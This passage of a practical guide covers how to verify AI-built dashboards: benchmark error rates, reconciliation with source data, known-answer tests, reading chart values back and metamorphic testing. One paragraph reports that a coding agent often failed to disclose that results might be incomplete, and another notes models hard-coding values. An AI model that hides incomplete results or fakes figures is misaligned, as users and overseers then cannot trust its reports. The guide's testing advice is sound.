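*Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts* (Suleymanli, Lageweg and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks closer to everyday use. The researchers wrote 25 questions that people might ask about data from Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch statistics office, and had eight models write code for a chart to answer each one. They scored every result by hand on 22 yes-or-no items covering the chart's appearance, the code and the data.

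One request was for the regional distribution of newborn boys and girls in the Caribbean Netherlands. All four programs the paper compares ran without an error, but only OpenAI's o1 drew what the user had asked for. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 grouped the births by year instead of region, and Claude 3.5 combined all the regions into a single average. A user who knew nothing about the data could still have caught these three mistakes by comparing the axis labels with the request.

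Data handling was the weakest of the three areas for every model, with scores from 4.9 out of 10 for Llama 3.1 to 7.4 for o1. Common faults included missing filters, wrong groupings and wrong columns. Some models, especially Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, also wrote values directly into the code. Some of the problems came from a separate search step that chose the data table. Its first choice was correct for only 36 per cent of the questions, although the incorrect tables were often close substitutes.

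The researchers also let Claude 3.7 run its code, look at the resulting chart and revise it, for up to 25 steps. Its data score was 9.4. The paper gives no score for Claude 3.7 without this loop, so it's unclear how much of its improvement over the other models came from the loop and how much from its being a newer model.

Even with a score of 9.43 out of 10, between 8 and 40 per cent of the charts had at least one fault in their data. Each of the 25 charts had seven data items, making 175 in all, and the score means that 10 of them failed. Those 10 failures could have been in as few as two charts or as many as ten.

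Interactive displays have more parts that can fail than static charts. *Beyond Static Charts* (2026) tested models on building chart interfaces with working controls and scored the results automatically. The code from the larger commercial models ran at least 99 per cent of the time, but this was almost no evidence that the data were right. Their scores for valid data ranged from 25 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 64 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus, and only 41.5 per cent of Claude's interfaces passed overall.

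*Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (2026) gives a more favourable figure. GPT-5.1 graded automatically generated analysis reports and gave 87.4 per cent of them full marks for factual accuracy and for consistency between the data and the charts. But it compared each report with only a sample of the computed results and did not recalculate every value, so some reports with full marks may contain errors outside the sample.

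### AI-written and human-written code

None of these rates shows whether a human programmer would have done better. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) is the largest direct comparison, covering 787,562 functions that people wrote for open-source projects. Three AI models each wrote a version of every function from its description, and the researchers compared these versions with the originals using static analysis, which examines code for faults without running it.

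In Python, the analysis flagged at least one defect in 55 per cent of the human functions, compared with 39 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 61 per cent for DeepSeek-Coder and 62 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder. Nearly half of all the defects flagged in human code came from a single habit, using parts of a program that are internal by convention, so the human figure is less bad than it looks. The AI figures may understate the problems, because the AI functions were about half as long and an analyser can only flag faults in code that is present. Improta and colleagues attribute the shorter length partly to missing error handling and missing checks for unusual cases.

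The researchers also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 tasks chosen because earlier models had done badly on them. Claude's code had 933 defects and the human code had 947. Claude's Python and Java functions were nearly as long as the human ones. But 30 per cent of Claude's functions had at least one security problem, compared with 23 per cent of the human ones.

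Static analysis reveals little about wrong figures, though, because the code that produces them can be valid, as was the sales query in the previous section that counted some orders twice. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) examined AI-written changes to public projects, and only 6 per cent of the 484,366 issues that the analysers found concerned correctness.

Bug fixes are more direct evidence. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) identified 850,157 changes by Claude Code in public projects. Developers later reversed 1.1 per cent of Claude's changes and 1.6 per cent of human ones. When a person fixed a bug in a file, Claude had made the previous change to that file only a third as often as its share of the work would predict. OpenHands, another coding agent, did as well on the bug-fix measure, but developers reversed its changes more often than human ones.

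Two other studies from 2026 found little difference. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that human contributions were slightly more likely than agents' to introduce a bug. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* followed developers at one company. In the week after an AI-written change, they were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they were busier in general and not just fixing more bugs.

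These results are good evidence that AI-written code does not have many more bugs of the kind developers notice, but much weaker evidence about silent failures. If nobody notices that a headline figure is wrong, nobody fixes it, and the change that introduced it counts as a success. Khosravani and Mockus's second measure also leaves out bugs that Claude fixed itself, and more than half of Claude's changes had descriptions that suggest bug fixing. Open-source projects also often have developers who read the code, and a vibe-coded dashboard has none.

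### From benchmark rates to a real tool

A plain total from one clean table is much less likely to be wrong than any of the headline error rates suggests, because benchmark designers choose difficult tasks. A test that every model passes can't be used to compare them. Tang and colleagues, for example, rejected documents in which the evidence was not scattered enough. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same models on an older, simpler chart benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro scored 96 per cent or more, compared with about half of the available points on their own benchmark. On a benchmark of financial questions, DS-STAR answered 86 per cent of the easy ones correctly and 23 per cent of the hard ones.

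Most of the benchmarks also score a model's output before any user has complained about it. Tools in use get corrected, so their faults should become rarer with time. But these corrections mostly fix errors that users notice, such as a blank chart or a total that is ten times too large, so a growing share of the remaining errors are plausible ones.

Other differences make a real tool riskier than a benchmark task. *DashArena* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks mostly test single charts, whereas a dashboard may show dozens of figures. If each of 20 figures independently had a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 33 per cent. In practice the figures share queries, so errors come in clusters. A completely correct dashboard is therefore more likely than in this calculation, but a single fault can make many figures wrong at once.

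Most of these results are for models that have since been replaced, and the newer models in *ArrivalBench* did much better when told what to watch for. Old error rates are therefore poor forecasts for new models, but they are still a useful starting guess for a tool that nobody has checked.

### How much checking is worth doing

The right depth of checking depends on three quantities: how likely a figure is to be wrong, what one decision based on the wrong figure would cost, and how many such decisions people would make before anyone noticed. Multiplying them gives the expected loss:

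**expected loss = chance of error × cost of one wrong decision × decisions before discovery**

A check is worth doing if it costs less than the expected loss multiplied by the share of errors it would catch.

Suppose a shop reorders stock every week using a figure from an AI-built dashboard. The figure has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, each bad order costs $400, and an error would probably last ten weeks. The expected loss is 0.05 × $400 × 10, or $200. An hour of checking that costs $50 and catches 80 per cent of errors would prevent $160 of that loss on average, so it is worth doing. If the shop needed the figure for only one order, the expected loss would be $20, and a few minutes of checking would be enough.

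The chance of error is the hardest of the three to estimate. For an unchecked tool that joins tables, filters records or takes in new data, a reasonable starting guess is between 7 per cent, the error rate measured for GPT-5.6 Sol's pipelines, and 40 per cent, the rate for DS-STAR's analyses. For a simple total from one table, a few per cent is more reasonable. The estimate should go back up after an edit to the tool, even for figures that the edit was not supposed to change.

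Checking some of the figures improves the guess at the error rate, though more slowly than people tend to expect. If 20 independent figures are all correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Bringing that limit down to 5 per cent takes about 60 independent figures, all correct. Figures from the same query are not independent, so checking a few from each query is better than checking many from one.

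A silent failure can affect many decisions before anyone discovers it. A wrong number in a one-off presentation may affect one meeting, while the same number on a dashboard can affect every weekly order for a year. For a long-lived tool, a modest weekly check can therefore be more useful than a thorough inspection on the first day, because it limits how long any error can last.

Average error rates are a poor guide when a single mistake could be ruinous or irreversible, as with a drug dose or a decision to close a factory. In these cases, it is sensible to assume the figure is wrong until someone has recalculated it from the source data without using the tool.

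## Comparing what is displayed with the source data

Reconciliation means computing a figure from the source data without using the tool, then comparing the result with the displayed value. Even a very small version is worth doing. Replit's instructions for building a dashboard with its agent tell users to verify at least one number against the source, and to export the data once and check a row. A fuller version has four steps:

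1. Write down what the figure is supposed to mean.
2. Compute it from the source data by a separate route.
3. Read the displayed value back from the screen.
4. Compare the two, within a tolerance chosen in advance.

The tester sets the definition before looking at the displayed number because people easily justify a number they have already seen. If the dashboard shows 55 customers and the tester's query returns 61, the tester will be tempted to look for six to exclude.

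### Writing the definition

A label such as "average rental price per day" can describe at least two calculations. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) gives the example of two films that each cost $6 to rent, one for two days and the other for six. Averaging the daily prices, $3 and $1, gives $2.00. Dividing the average price by the average duration gives $1.50.

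The gap can be much larger. BIRD, a widely used benchmark for turning questions into database queries, includes a question about how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a particular bank. The reference answer is 2,260 because the reference query counts an account once for every matching row. Counting each account only once gives 55.

AI models often make such choices without mentioning them. Xu and colleagues tested two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and two versions of GPT-6, Sol and Luna, on 204 requests that each left one choice open. The prompt asked the models to state any important assumption and to provide queries for other interpretations. Sonnet returned both interpretations for 58 per cent of the requests where it could compute both, and Luna did so for 15 per cent.

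A usable definition for a shop might be "Revenue for March is the sum of order amounts, counting each order once, for orders placed in March by New York time, excluding cancelled orders." An average also needs a rule for orders with no recorded amount, and a ranking needs a rule for ties. If somebody else commissioned the tool, it helps to ask them what they wanted to measure. Adobe's *Diagnosing a data discrepancy* lists this step first in its checklist for reports that disagree with a query.

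### Computing the figure by a separate route

The second calculation should share as little as possible with the tool. If the tool gets its orders through an API, the tester can query the database directly or download the orders as a file and add them up in a spreadsheet.

In *A Multimodal Type 2 Diabetes Registry on DHIS2*, Purkayastha, Perumbilly and colleagues (2026) loaded data from glucose monitors, wearable devices and clinics into a health database, then compared 64.9 million stored values with the source files. For the hourly sensor summaries, the comparison reused the loader's own code, so it would have repeated any mistake in that code. They therefore recalculated the glucose summaries for 200 randomly chosen participants with a separately written program, and all 464,210 values agreed.

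A person who knows the data is a good choice to write the second query, but people get queries wrong too. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) checked 200 of the BIRD benchmark's reference answers by hand and judged 68 (34 per cent) incorrect. The benchmark's own team had meanwhile run an expert review, which left 47 of those errors unchanged. BIRD's questions are harder than calculating a monthly total, and some of the errors come from ambiguous wording or inconsistent data. Still, when the tool and the second query disagree, the tool may be right.

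A second AI model is faster than a person. If its answer differs from the tool's, the tester has something definite to investigate. Agreement is harder to interpret, because both may be wrong in the same way. The chance that both are wrong is:

**p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is zero if they are independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study 15 open-weight models judging whether statements were true. One method of reading the judgements from the models' internal signals gave an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families.

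If two queries each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1 per cent of the time. A correlation of 0.26 between their errors raises that to 3.3 per cent, and 0.36 raises it to 4.2 per cent. Changing to another developer's model therefore helps less than one might hope, and in Gorbett and colleagues' data the benefit was inconsistent. Errors in figures are somewhat easier to detect than errors in true-or-false statements, though, because two wrong queries may return different numbers.

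*What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) gives more support for combining AI judges from different providers. It found that such judges seemed to detect different failures in database queries. A second provider costs little, so using one is sensible, but agreement between the judges doesn't prove that a result is correct.

Models often share a mistake because they have misread the same instruction. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 48 programs that coding agents had written from one specification, using models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A majority vote among three programs still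 cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

The second model should therefore get the written definition and a description of the tables, but not the tool's code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that an AI reviewer without an outside specification can only check code against itself. Working out the answer for a few records by hand adds a further safeguard, since it also tests whether the definition makes sense.

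### Known answers and live data

A known-answer dataset is a small, invented set of records for which the tester has worked out the correct results by hand. It is most useful when each likely mistake produces a different wrong answer. Here are five orders for testing the definition of March revenue given above:

| Amount | What makes the order awkward | Total if the tool handles it wrongly |
|---|---|---|
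| $1 | The database holds it twice, under one order number | $1,112 |
| $10 | The customer paid in two instalments | $1,121 |
| $100 | The customer has not paid yet | $1,011 |
| $1,000 | It arrived at 10 p.m. on 31 March in New York, which is 1 April in UTC | $111 |
| $10,000 | The customer cancelled it | $11,111 |

The correct total is $1,111. A query that joins orders to payments could make both the second and third mistakes and return $1,021. The tester can identify both mistakes from the changed digits, whereas with ordinary amounts the tester would learn only that the total was wrong.

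Such a small dataset cannot reveal faults that depend on the amount of data. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined an AI agent whose software cut off long results before the model saw them. The software cut only 2.5 per cent of 864 recorded results, mostly long lists, so a tester who tried a few short queries would probably have missed the fault. A second known-answer dataset of a few thousand identical $1 orders helps because it will exceed most limits and its total is obvious.

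A tester should use both invented orders and live data, because live data contain oddities that nobody thought to invent. The invented orders belong in a separate copy of the database, since any left in the real one become placeholder data.

### Reading the value back from the display

For a headline figure, the tester can copy the text. If the figure is rounded, as in "$65.7K", a tooltip or an export may give the exact amount. The browser's element inspector is better than its "view source" command, because the inspector shows the page after the program has filled in the values.

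Many web charts are SVG drawings, which store each shape as text with coordinates. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, describe how to turn such coordinates back into data. On an ordinary linear axis:

**position = a × value + b**

Two labelled ticks are enough to find a and b. Suppose the $0 tick is 300 pixels from the top of the chart and the $80,000 tick is 100. Each pixel then represents $400. A bar whose top is 269 pixels down is 31 pixels tall, so it shows $12,400.

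Sun and Xiao found that this method typically recovers three to four significant figures, limited mainly by how precisely one can read the axis. The error is about 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the axis range, or $8 to $80 in this example, which is small enough to detect a missing page of orders but not always a single missing order.

A plotting library may offer an easier route. In Matplotlib, a common Python library, the object for a bar chart contains both the underlying values and the drawn bars:

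```python
bars = ax.bar(regions, sales)
print(bars.datavalues)                              # values supplied
print([bar.get_height() for bar in bars])           # heights drawn
print([t.get_text() for t in ax.get_xticklabels()]) # labels shown
```

Testers need the labels as well as the values, or they will miss cases where a correct figure appears under the wrong region. When both drawn heights and supplied values are available, testers should prefer the heights, because only the heights reflect what a user sees.

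Some charts are drawn on a canvas, which leaves pixels but no separate shapes to inspect. For these, the tester can log the values as the code passes them to the plotting functions. *VisCodeBench* (Nguyen, Elton and colleagues, 2026) notes that values from either logs or SVG files need some tidying, such as putting numbers and month names into one format. It also warns that a strict comparison can fail an entire chart because of one misplaced point. A point-by-point list of differences is more useful than a single pass or fail result.

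Reading values from a screenshot is the last resort. Poličar, Pevcin and Zupan (2026), in *Generating Statistical Charts with Validation-Driven LLM Workflows*, asked 16 models questions about chart images. The best model answered only 92 per cent of the value-reading questions correctly, even with close answers accepted. *PlotGround* (2026), a test of reading scientific charts, allows an error of 5 per cent either way. On a total of $65,720, that would let a difference of almost $3,300 go undetected.

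### Choosing a tolerance

A tolerance should reflect a known reason for the two values to differ, usually rounding. A display of "$65.7K" stands for anything from $65,650 to $65,750, so a tester should allow $50 either way.

Some systems allow displayed figures to differ from the source data by a fixed percentage. Singh and Sharma (2026), in *From Question-First to Analyst-First*, describe a reporting product that runs a separate query for each figure and withholds the figure if it differs from the query result by more than 1 per cent of the larger value. They chose this limit to allow for small rounding differences while catching large errors, such as using the wrong column. But 1 per cent of $65,720 is $657, so if the average order is $124, a dashboard could omit five orders and still pass. Counts don't need rounding, so they should match exactly.

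Matching counts and totals do not prove that the records agree. Soda, a company that makes data-quality software, calls comparing totals and row counts an efficient, high-level signal. In Purkayastha and colleagues' database, however, a full comparison found four faults that sampling and counting had missed, none of them a wrong value. For example, 2,229 photographs lacked their preview images, and 129,916 hours of humidity data lacked a list of flagged readings. Where the dataset is small enough, the tester should match every record by its identifier and list the unmatched records on both sides.

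Differences in time zone can move records between days without changing the overall total. When Purkayastha and colleagues counted days by local time instead of UTC, the number of days with glucose data changed for 191 of 2,245 participants. If daily figures disagree but the overall total is right, the time zone is a good first thing to check.

Missing values can produce false agreement. If the tool and the tester's query both filter by a term the database does not use, both return nothing and appear to match. Purkayastha and colleagues counted two blanks as agreement only if the source gave a reason to expect a blank, and reported those pairs separately.

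Duplicate records can do the same. The wearable data in their study repeated some sleep records exactly, so summing them would add 43 per cent to total sleep time. Two independent calculations would agree on the inflated total if neither removed the repeats. Comparing the number of rows with the number of distinct identifiers reveals the repeats.

Both routes also need the same filters, point in time and access rights. Cube, which makes financial planning software, warns that its dashboards leave out any data a user isn't allowed to see, so two colleagues can get different totals from the same dashboard, even when it is correct.

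### Finding 430 missing orders

Suppose a shop's database holds 530 orders worth $65,720, but its dashboard shows 100 orders worth $12,400. The tester knows that something is wrong, but the fault could be anywhere between the database and the screen. To find it, the tester records the count and the total at each point on the path:

| Point on the path | How to read it | Orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
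| Source database | Query it directly | 530 | $65,720 |
| API, all pages | Request every page with a short script | 530 | $65,720 |
| Data the tool received | Open the browser's network panel | 100 | $12,400 |
| Program state | Print the stored list of orders | 100 | $12,400 |
| Screen | Copy the displayed values | 100 | $12,400 |

The first mismatch is between the second and third rows. The API can supply all the orders, but the tool received only 100, so the fault is in the code that requests them:

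```js
const page = await (await fetch("/api/orders?limit=100")).json();
const orders = page.data;
```

This code reads the first page and stops. The rest of the program correctly processes the orders it receives, so studying the chart code would not reveal the error.

The dashboard's average order value would not reveal the missing orders, because it is $124 for both the 100 orders on the first page and all 530. Real averages would rarely match exactly, but the first page's average could easily be close to the true one.

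Which orders are missing can also help identify the cause. If the API lists the newest orders first and every missing order is older than the ones displayed, that suggests a page limit. If the missing orders are scattered across all dates, a filter or a join is more likely.

The repair is to keep requesting pages until there are none left:

```js
let orders = [];
let url = "/api/orders?limit=100";
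while (url) {
  const page = await (await fetch(url)).json();
  orders.push(...page.data);
  url = page.next;
}
```

The tester should then repeat the whole comparison, because the first fault may have hidden another. For instance, if the chart code drops everything after the 500th order, the loss appears only once the tool receives all 530 orders. The tester should also check that there are 530 distinct order numbers, because with some APIs, a new order that comes in while the tool is fetching pages can shift the list and make another order appear on two pages.

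Page limits are a common problem. In the Microsoft forum thread *Power Query using API returns more than 100 records*, a user named cameroon described an API that reported 259 records when only 100 had loaded. One reply suggested that the software might have been showing a preview. *API returns only 999 results*, a help page from the expense-management company Payhawk, explains a similar limit in Payhawk's API.

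An API's own count is not always reliable enough to check a display against. Paddle, a payments company, announced that from May 2026 its estimated total could be 100001, meaning "more than 100,000", or −1 when the system had skipped the count. It advises developers to follow the link to each next page instead of relying on the total.

The user also cannot rely on a coding agent to mention the limit. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools for AI agents, found that an agent generally reported obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often did not disclose that results might be incomplete.

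### Checking a written summary

Suppose the same dashboard, now repaired, displays this summary: "Orders peaked in March and then fell steadily. Most came from returning customers, thanks to the new loyalty scheme." The summary contains no numbers, so a check that looks only for numbers would pass it. But it makes four claims, and the tester can write a test for each. The monthly counts from January to May are 90, 110, 140, 85 and 105.

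| Claim | What would make it true | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Orders peaked in March | March has more orders than any other month | True |
| They then fell steadily | Each later month has fewer orders than the one before | False: orders rose from 85 to 105 in May |
| Most came from returning customers | Returning customers placed more than half of the orders | False: they placed 252 of 530, or 48 per cent |
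| The loyalty scheme was the cause | Nothing in the order data can settle this | Not enough information |

The mistake probably arose because returning customers were the largest group, ahead of new customers with 238 orders and guests with 40. The last verdict matters because a claim can lack support without being false. *ClaimDB* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims against databases, has separate categories for claims that the data support, contradict or cannot settle.

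*Evergreen* (Lee, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful way to plan these tests: split a summary into individual claims, sort them by their logic and turn each into a query. One example confirms a claim about "some" records, and one exception disproves a claim about "all" or "no" records. "Most" requires counting the whole group, and "highest" requires comparing every group. Vague words such as "sharply" need a threshold, which the tester should choose before seeing the result.

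A sentence can misreport the result of a correct query, so checking the query is not enough. *DataSTORM* (2026), which describes an AI system that writes reports from databases, includes a manual check of 50 numerical claims. The checker judged 47 of the 50 queries correct and none clearly wrong, but found that five claims misreported the result of their query and was unsure about two more.

The model that writes a summary may also have less data than the chart beside it. Geckoboard, a dashboard company, calculates its totals from all the data, but by default sends a connected AI assistant only 100 individual records. If the assistant uses those records to judge what "most" customers said, it could contradict a correct total on the same page.

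An AI model can do much of this checking if it provides the evidence for its verdicts. *Thucy* (2025) describes a claim checker that returns each verdict with the database queries that support it, so an analyst can rerun the queries instead of trusting the verdict.

### What reconciliation misses

If both calculations use the same wrong definition, they will agree. Singh and Sharma say their product's check covers the arithmetic, not whether the definition is right. For example, two independent queries can both return 2,260 accounts when the definition the manager had in mind gives 55. Recalculating won't reveal the mistake, so someone has to ask the manager which definition they meant.

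Reconciliation also covers only the states of the tool that the tester opens. A dashboard with filters for 20 regions, 12 months and three customer types has 720 combinations, not counting the "all" options. A fault may appear only after a reload or for a user with different access rights. Replit's instructions sensibly tell users to toggle a filter and confirm that every card and chart changes, but a changed number can still be wrong. Metamorphic tests, which change the input and check that the output changes as it should, can cover more of these states without needing a separate expected answer for each one.

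A chart can be wrong even when every value behind it is right, as with the evenly spaced points in the chart of Kevin Warsh's statements. Measuring the points' positions would have revealed that error only if the tester compared the horizontal gaps with the dates. A bug in the charting library could cause a similar error. A person looking at the finished chart may notice such errors in seconds, even though comparing values cannot detect them.

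## Changing the data to see whether the display follows

A tester can find errors in a dashboard's total without knowing the correct value. Adding a $1,000 order should raise the total by $1,000, so if it rises by $2,000 or doesn't change, something is wrong. This test needs only a rule for how a figure should change, not the second calculation of every figure that reconciliation requires.

In metamorphic testing, the tester runs a program on some ordinary input, changes the input, runs it again and checks whether the two outputs differ as expected. The rule for how the outputs should relate is called a metamorphic relation. According to *Scalability and Validation of Big Data Bioinformatics Software*, Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 1998 for programs whose correct output nobody knows. In one example, the program counts how many fragments of genetic material in a sample come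 from each gene. The true counts are unknown, but if the tester duplicates all the fragments from one gene, the count for that gene should double.

### Which changes should show

*An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design* (Kindlmann and Scheidegger, 2014) gives a general account of how a picture should respond to its data. It separates data from the way a computer stores them. A set of countries has no natural order, for example, but a file has to list them in some order. The picture should stay the same if only the storage changes, but it should change if the data change. An important change in the data should also produce a change in the picture that viewers can notice and understand.

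All of this follows from one equation:

**v ∘ r₂ ∘ α = ω ∘ v ∘ r₁**

Each side is a series of steps, read from right to left. On the left, α changes the data, r₂ stores the result and v draws it. On the right, r₁ stores the original data, v draws it, and ω changes the finished picture. Both sides should produce the same picture. If α doubles every sales figure, ω should double the height of every bar, provided the axis stays the same.

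Kindlmann and Scheidegger name four ways for this to fail:

- **Hallucinator:** the picture changes although only the storage did. On a map of taxi journeys, a district can seem full of pick-ups or full of drop-offs depending on which dots the program draws last.
- **Confuser:** the data change and the viewer can't see it.
- **Jumbler:** an important change does alter the picture, but not in a way that viewers can easily interpret.
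- **Misleader:** the picture changes strikingly when nothing important has happened. A network diagram may rearrange itself completely after someone adds a few links that leave the ranking of its points unchanged.

Some confusers (changes to the data that leave the display unchanged) are unavoidable. For example, a correct total stays the same when $10 moves from one order to another. *What are Table Cartograms Good for Anyway?* (2021) argues that all visualizations have confusers, and that designers should choose which ones to accept according to the task.

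In the algebra, the confuser of a display is the set of all data changes that leave it looking the same. The confuser of a total contains the changes that cancel out. A hard-coded value is the extreme case because its confuser contains every possible change, so a tester can expose it with almost any large edit that should change the displayed figure.

### A formula for testing charts

McNutt and colleagues combined this account with metamorphic testing. They define a metamorphic test for visualization, or MTV, as:

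**MTV(Eq, α, ω)x = Eq(v(α(x)), ω(v(x)))**

- **x** is the chart's specification together with its data.
- **v** is the system that draws the chart.
- **α** is the change that the tester makes to the input.
- **ω** is the change that the tester expects in the picture.
- **Eq** is the comparison that decides whether two pictures count as equal.

Suppose a dashboard shows a total of $65,720, and α adds an order for $1,000 to the data x. The original display is v(x), and ω changes its total to the expected $66,720. The tool passes, and the result is true, if v(α(x)), the display it draws from the enlarged data, also shows $66,720. Otherwise the result is false.

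McNutt and colleagues were looking for charts that suit their data badly, so they assumed that v works properly. In an AI-built tool, the code between the data and the screen is the most likely source of errors. A tester can use the same formula with v standing for all of that code, and a failure may then indicate a bug.

Their prototype covers four tests, all with ω set to "no change". The shuffle test puts the rows of the data in a random order, redraws the chart and counts how many pixels differ. On a scatterplot of country statistics, the test showed that some points were hiding others and that the row order determined which ones were visible.

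Shuffling the rows can also expose the coding error from an earlier section, in which a program sorted the sales values but not the region labels. With the regions in the order North, South, East, the chart gave North 290 instead of 410. If shuffling puts the rows in the order South, East, North, the same code happens to give every region its correct value, so North's bar rises from 290 to 410 although no sales figure has changed. The tester should compare the value beside each label instead of the pixels, because a correct chart may also show the bars in a new order.

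The bootstrap test asks whether a pattern depends on a few unusual rows. For each bar, the program draws a random sample of that bar's own rows, equal in number to the originals. It can pick the same row more than once and miss others. It then redraws the chart and checks whether the bars still have the same order of height. McNutt and colleagues ran this 100 times on each of four charts that looked identical, with average sales higher for Y than for X:

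| Data behind the chart | Runs in which Y stayed higher |
|---|---|
| No obvious problem | 100 |
| One extreme value | 66 |
| One value repeated, perhaps by mistake | 99 |
| Very few records | 71 |

A bootstrap sample leaves out any given row a little over a third of the time, which probably explains the 34 failures with the extreme value. The bootstrap almost never caught the repeated value, so it can't replace counting distinct identifiers.

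The record-contraction test deals with groups of unequal size. It finds the bar with the fewest records, randomly removes records from the other bars until they all have that number, and checks whether the bars stay in the same order by height. On the chart of total energy use, which fell in 2012 because most countries were missing from that year's data, this would make the fall disappear.

The randomize test destroys the pattern by shuffling which values belong to which category. A chart that hardly changes is worrying, because it means the original pattern was no stronger than chance.

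### The experiment and its false alarms

To evaluate the tests, McNutt and colleagues generated 600 artificial datasets, each with two groups, X and Y. Both groups started with 50 records drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution, which had a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. They then altered Y in one of four ways, by changing its mean, its number of records, its number of extreme values or its spread. They used five strengths of each alteration and 30 datasets at each strength.

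The simulation drew every dataset as a two-bar chart of averages, ran the bootstrap, contraction and randomize tests 100 times each, and measured how much the difference in bar height varied. The variation generally grew as samples shrank, extreme values accumulated and spread increased, which is what the tests should detect. The randomize test responded most when the groups really differed, also as intended. The simulation left out the shuffle test because row order does not affect a bar chart of averages.

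The experiment does not give a false-alarm rate because the researchers measured variation on a continuous scale and never set a level at which the system should warn the user. They acknowledge that the shuffle test can raise false alarms, since overlapping points are sometimes harmless. The test has an adjustable pixel threshold to reduce these errors. The researchers also caution that people may take a lack of warnings as an endorsement.

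The simulation is only indirect evidence for someone checking an AI-built tool, because its datasets contained fragile patterns but the code that drew them was correct. In three of the four tests, a chart passes if the picture stays the same. A chart with every bar typed into the code would therefore look identical after shuffling and keep its bar order in all 100 bootstrap runs. McNutt and colleagues do note that a chart is suspect if it barely changes when many records are removed. To find hard-coded values, a tester needs to change the data in ways that should change the display.

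### A test list for a dashboard

The following tests suit a dashboard that reports on a shop's orders. The tester should run them on a copy of the tool connected to a copy of the database, and undo each change before making the next.

| Change | What should happen | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reload without changing anything | Every figure stays the same | Unsaved changes, random or sample data |
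| Shuffle the stored rows | Every label keeps its value | Values attached by position |
| Add one $1,000 order | The total rises by $1,000 and the count by one | Hard-coded totals, page limits, faulty joins |
| Double every amount | Totals and averages double; counts and shares stay the same | Hard-coded amounts, fixed sums added in the code |
| Add a large order in one region | That region's share rises and the others fall | Hard-coded shares |
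| Select each value of a filter in turn | The parts add up to the unfiltered total | Missing categories, double counting |
| Move one record to a much later date | Its point moves along the axis | Dates treated as names |
| Delete all records | The page says that there are no orders | Placeholder data, averages of nothing |
| Cut off the data feed | The page shows an error | Hidden errors, fallback figures |

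Doubling every amount should leave shares unchanged, so a hard-coded share of 48 per cent passes that test. The list therefore also includes an order that should change the shares. The tester should aim for a set of tests in which every displayed value, including the sentences, has to change at least once.

The $1,000 order is more useful if it has an awkward feature like those in the known-answer dataset, such as payment in two instalments. The amount must also be large enough to change the displayed total, since an extra $10 would probably leave "$65.7K" unchanged. Rounding can also produce small mismatches when the data is doubled. A total of $65,749 appears as "$65.7K", but twice that amount appears as "$131.5K" rather than "$131.4K".

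When orders are filtered by customer type, the counts for new customers, returning customers and guests should add up to the count for all customers. In the example from the previous section, 238, 252 and 40 make 530. The rule works for sums and counts of records, provided the categories don't overlap. It does not work for averages, or for the number of different customers per month, because someone who buys in both March and April counts in each. Records with a blank category are a common cause of mismatches. In SQL, a blank (NULL) region matches neither "equal to North" nor "not equal to North", so an order without a region can be missing from both groups.

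This rule makes it easy to check the many filter settings that reconciliation leaves unchecked. A short script can open all 720 combinations of region, month and customer type and add up their order counts. SQLancer, an established tool for finding bugs in databases, uses a similar relation between a query and its parts.

Deleting the records and cutting off the feed should produce different screens. A page that shows "0 overdue invoices" in both cases has the fault described earlier, in which the code turns any error into a zero. Showing the last known figures during an outage is acceptable if the page clearly gives their date. Blocking requests in the browser tests only the link between the page and its server, so the tester should also stop the database behind the server.

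The date test would have shown that the chart of Kevin Warsh's statements spaced its points evenly instead of by date. Changing a statement's date to two years later, but still before the next statement, would have changed the point's label without moving the point.

Dashboards often show the same number in several places, such as a headline, a chart and a table. *Semantic Snapping for Guided Multi-View Visualization Design* (2021) extends Kindlmann and Scheidegger's principles to displays with several charts, where the same data should look the same in each. After any of the listed changes to the data, every copy of a number should have changed by the same amount.

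### The peak-year label

Steve's pension dashboard had a hard-coded headline naming 2008 as the year when workers outnumbered retirees by the most. A tester who had no idea which year was right could have found the fault by adding 20 million workers to some other year, such as 2005. No real surplus came near that size, so the headline should switch to 2005. In outline, an automatic version is:

```python
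shown = read_label("peak-year")           # 2008
other = choose_different_year(shown)      # 2005
add_workers(other, 20_000_000)
reload_page()
assert read_label("peak-year") == other   # fails: still 2008
```

The tester has to alter a year other than the one displayed. If the tester had added the workers to 2008, the label would have become correct by accident and the test would have passed.

If the label doesn't change, the rest of the page can help explain why. If the chart's line jumps at 2005 but the label stays at 2008, the label isn't computed from the same data as the chart. If neither changes, the tool may be using saved results or a different database, and the tester needs to check for this before drawing any conclusion about the label.

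A tester can check written summaries in a similar way. The shop's summary listed March as the peak month for orders, with 140 against 85 in April. If the tester swaps those two counts in the data and asks the tool for a new summary, the new one should list April as the peak.

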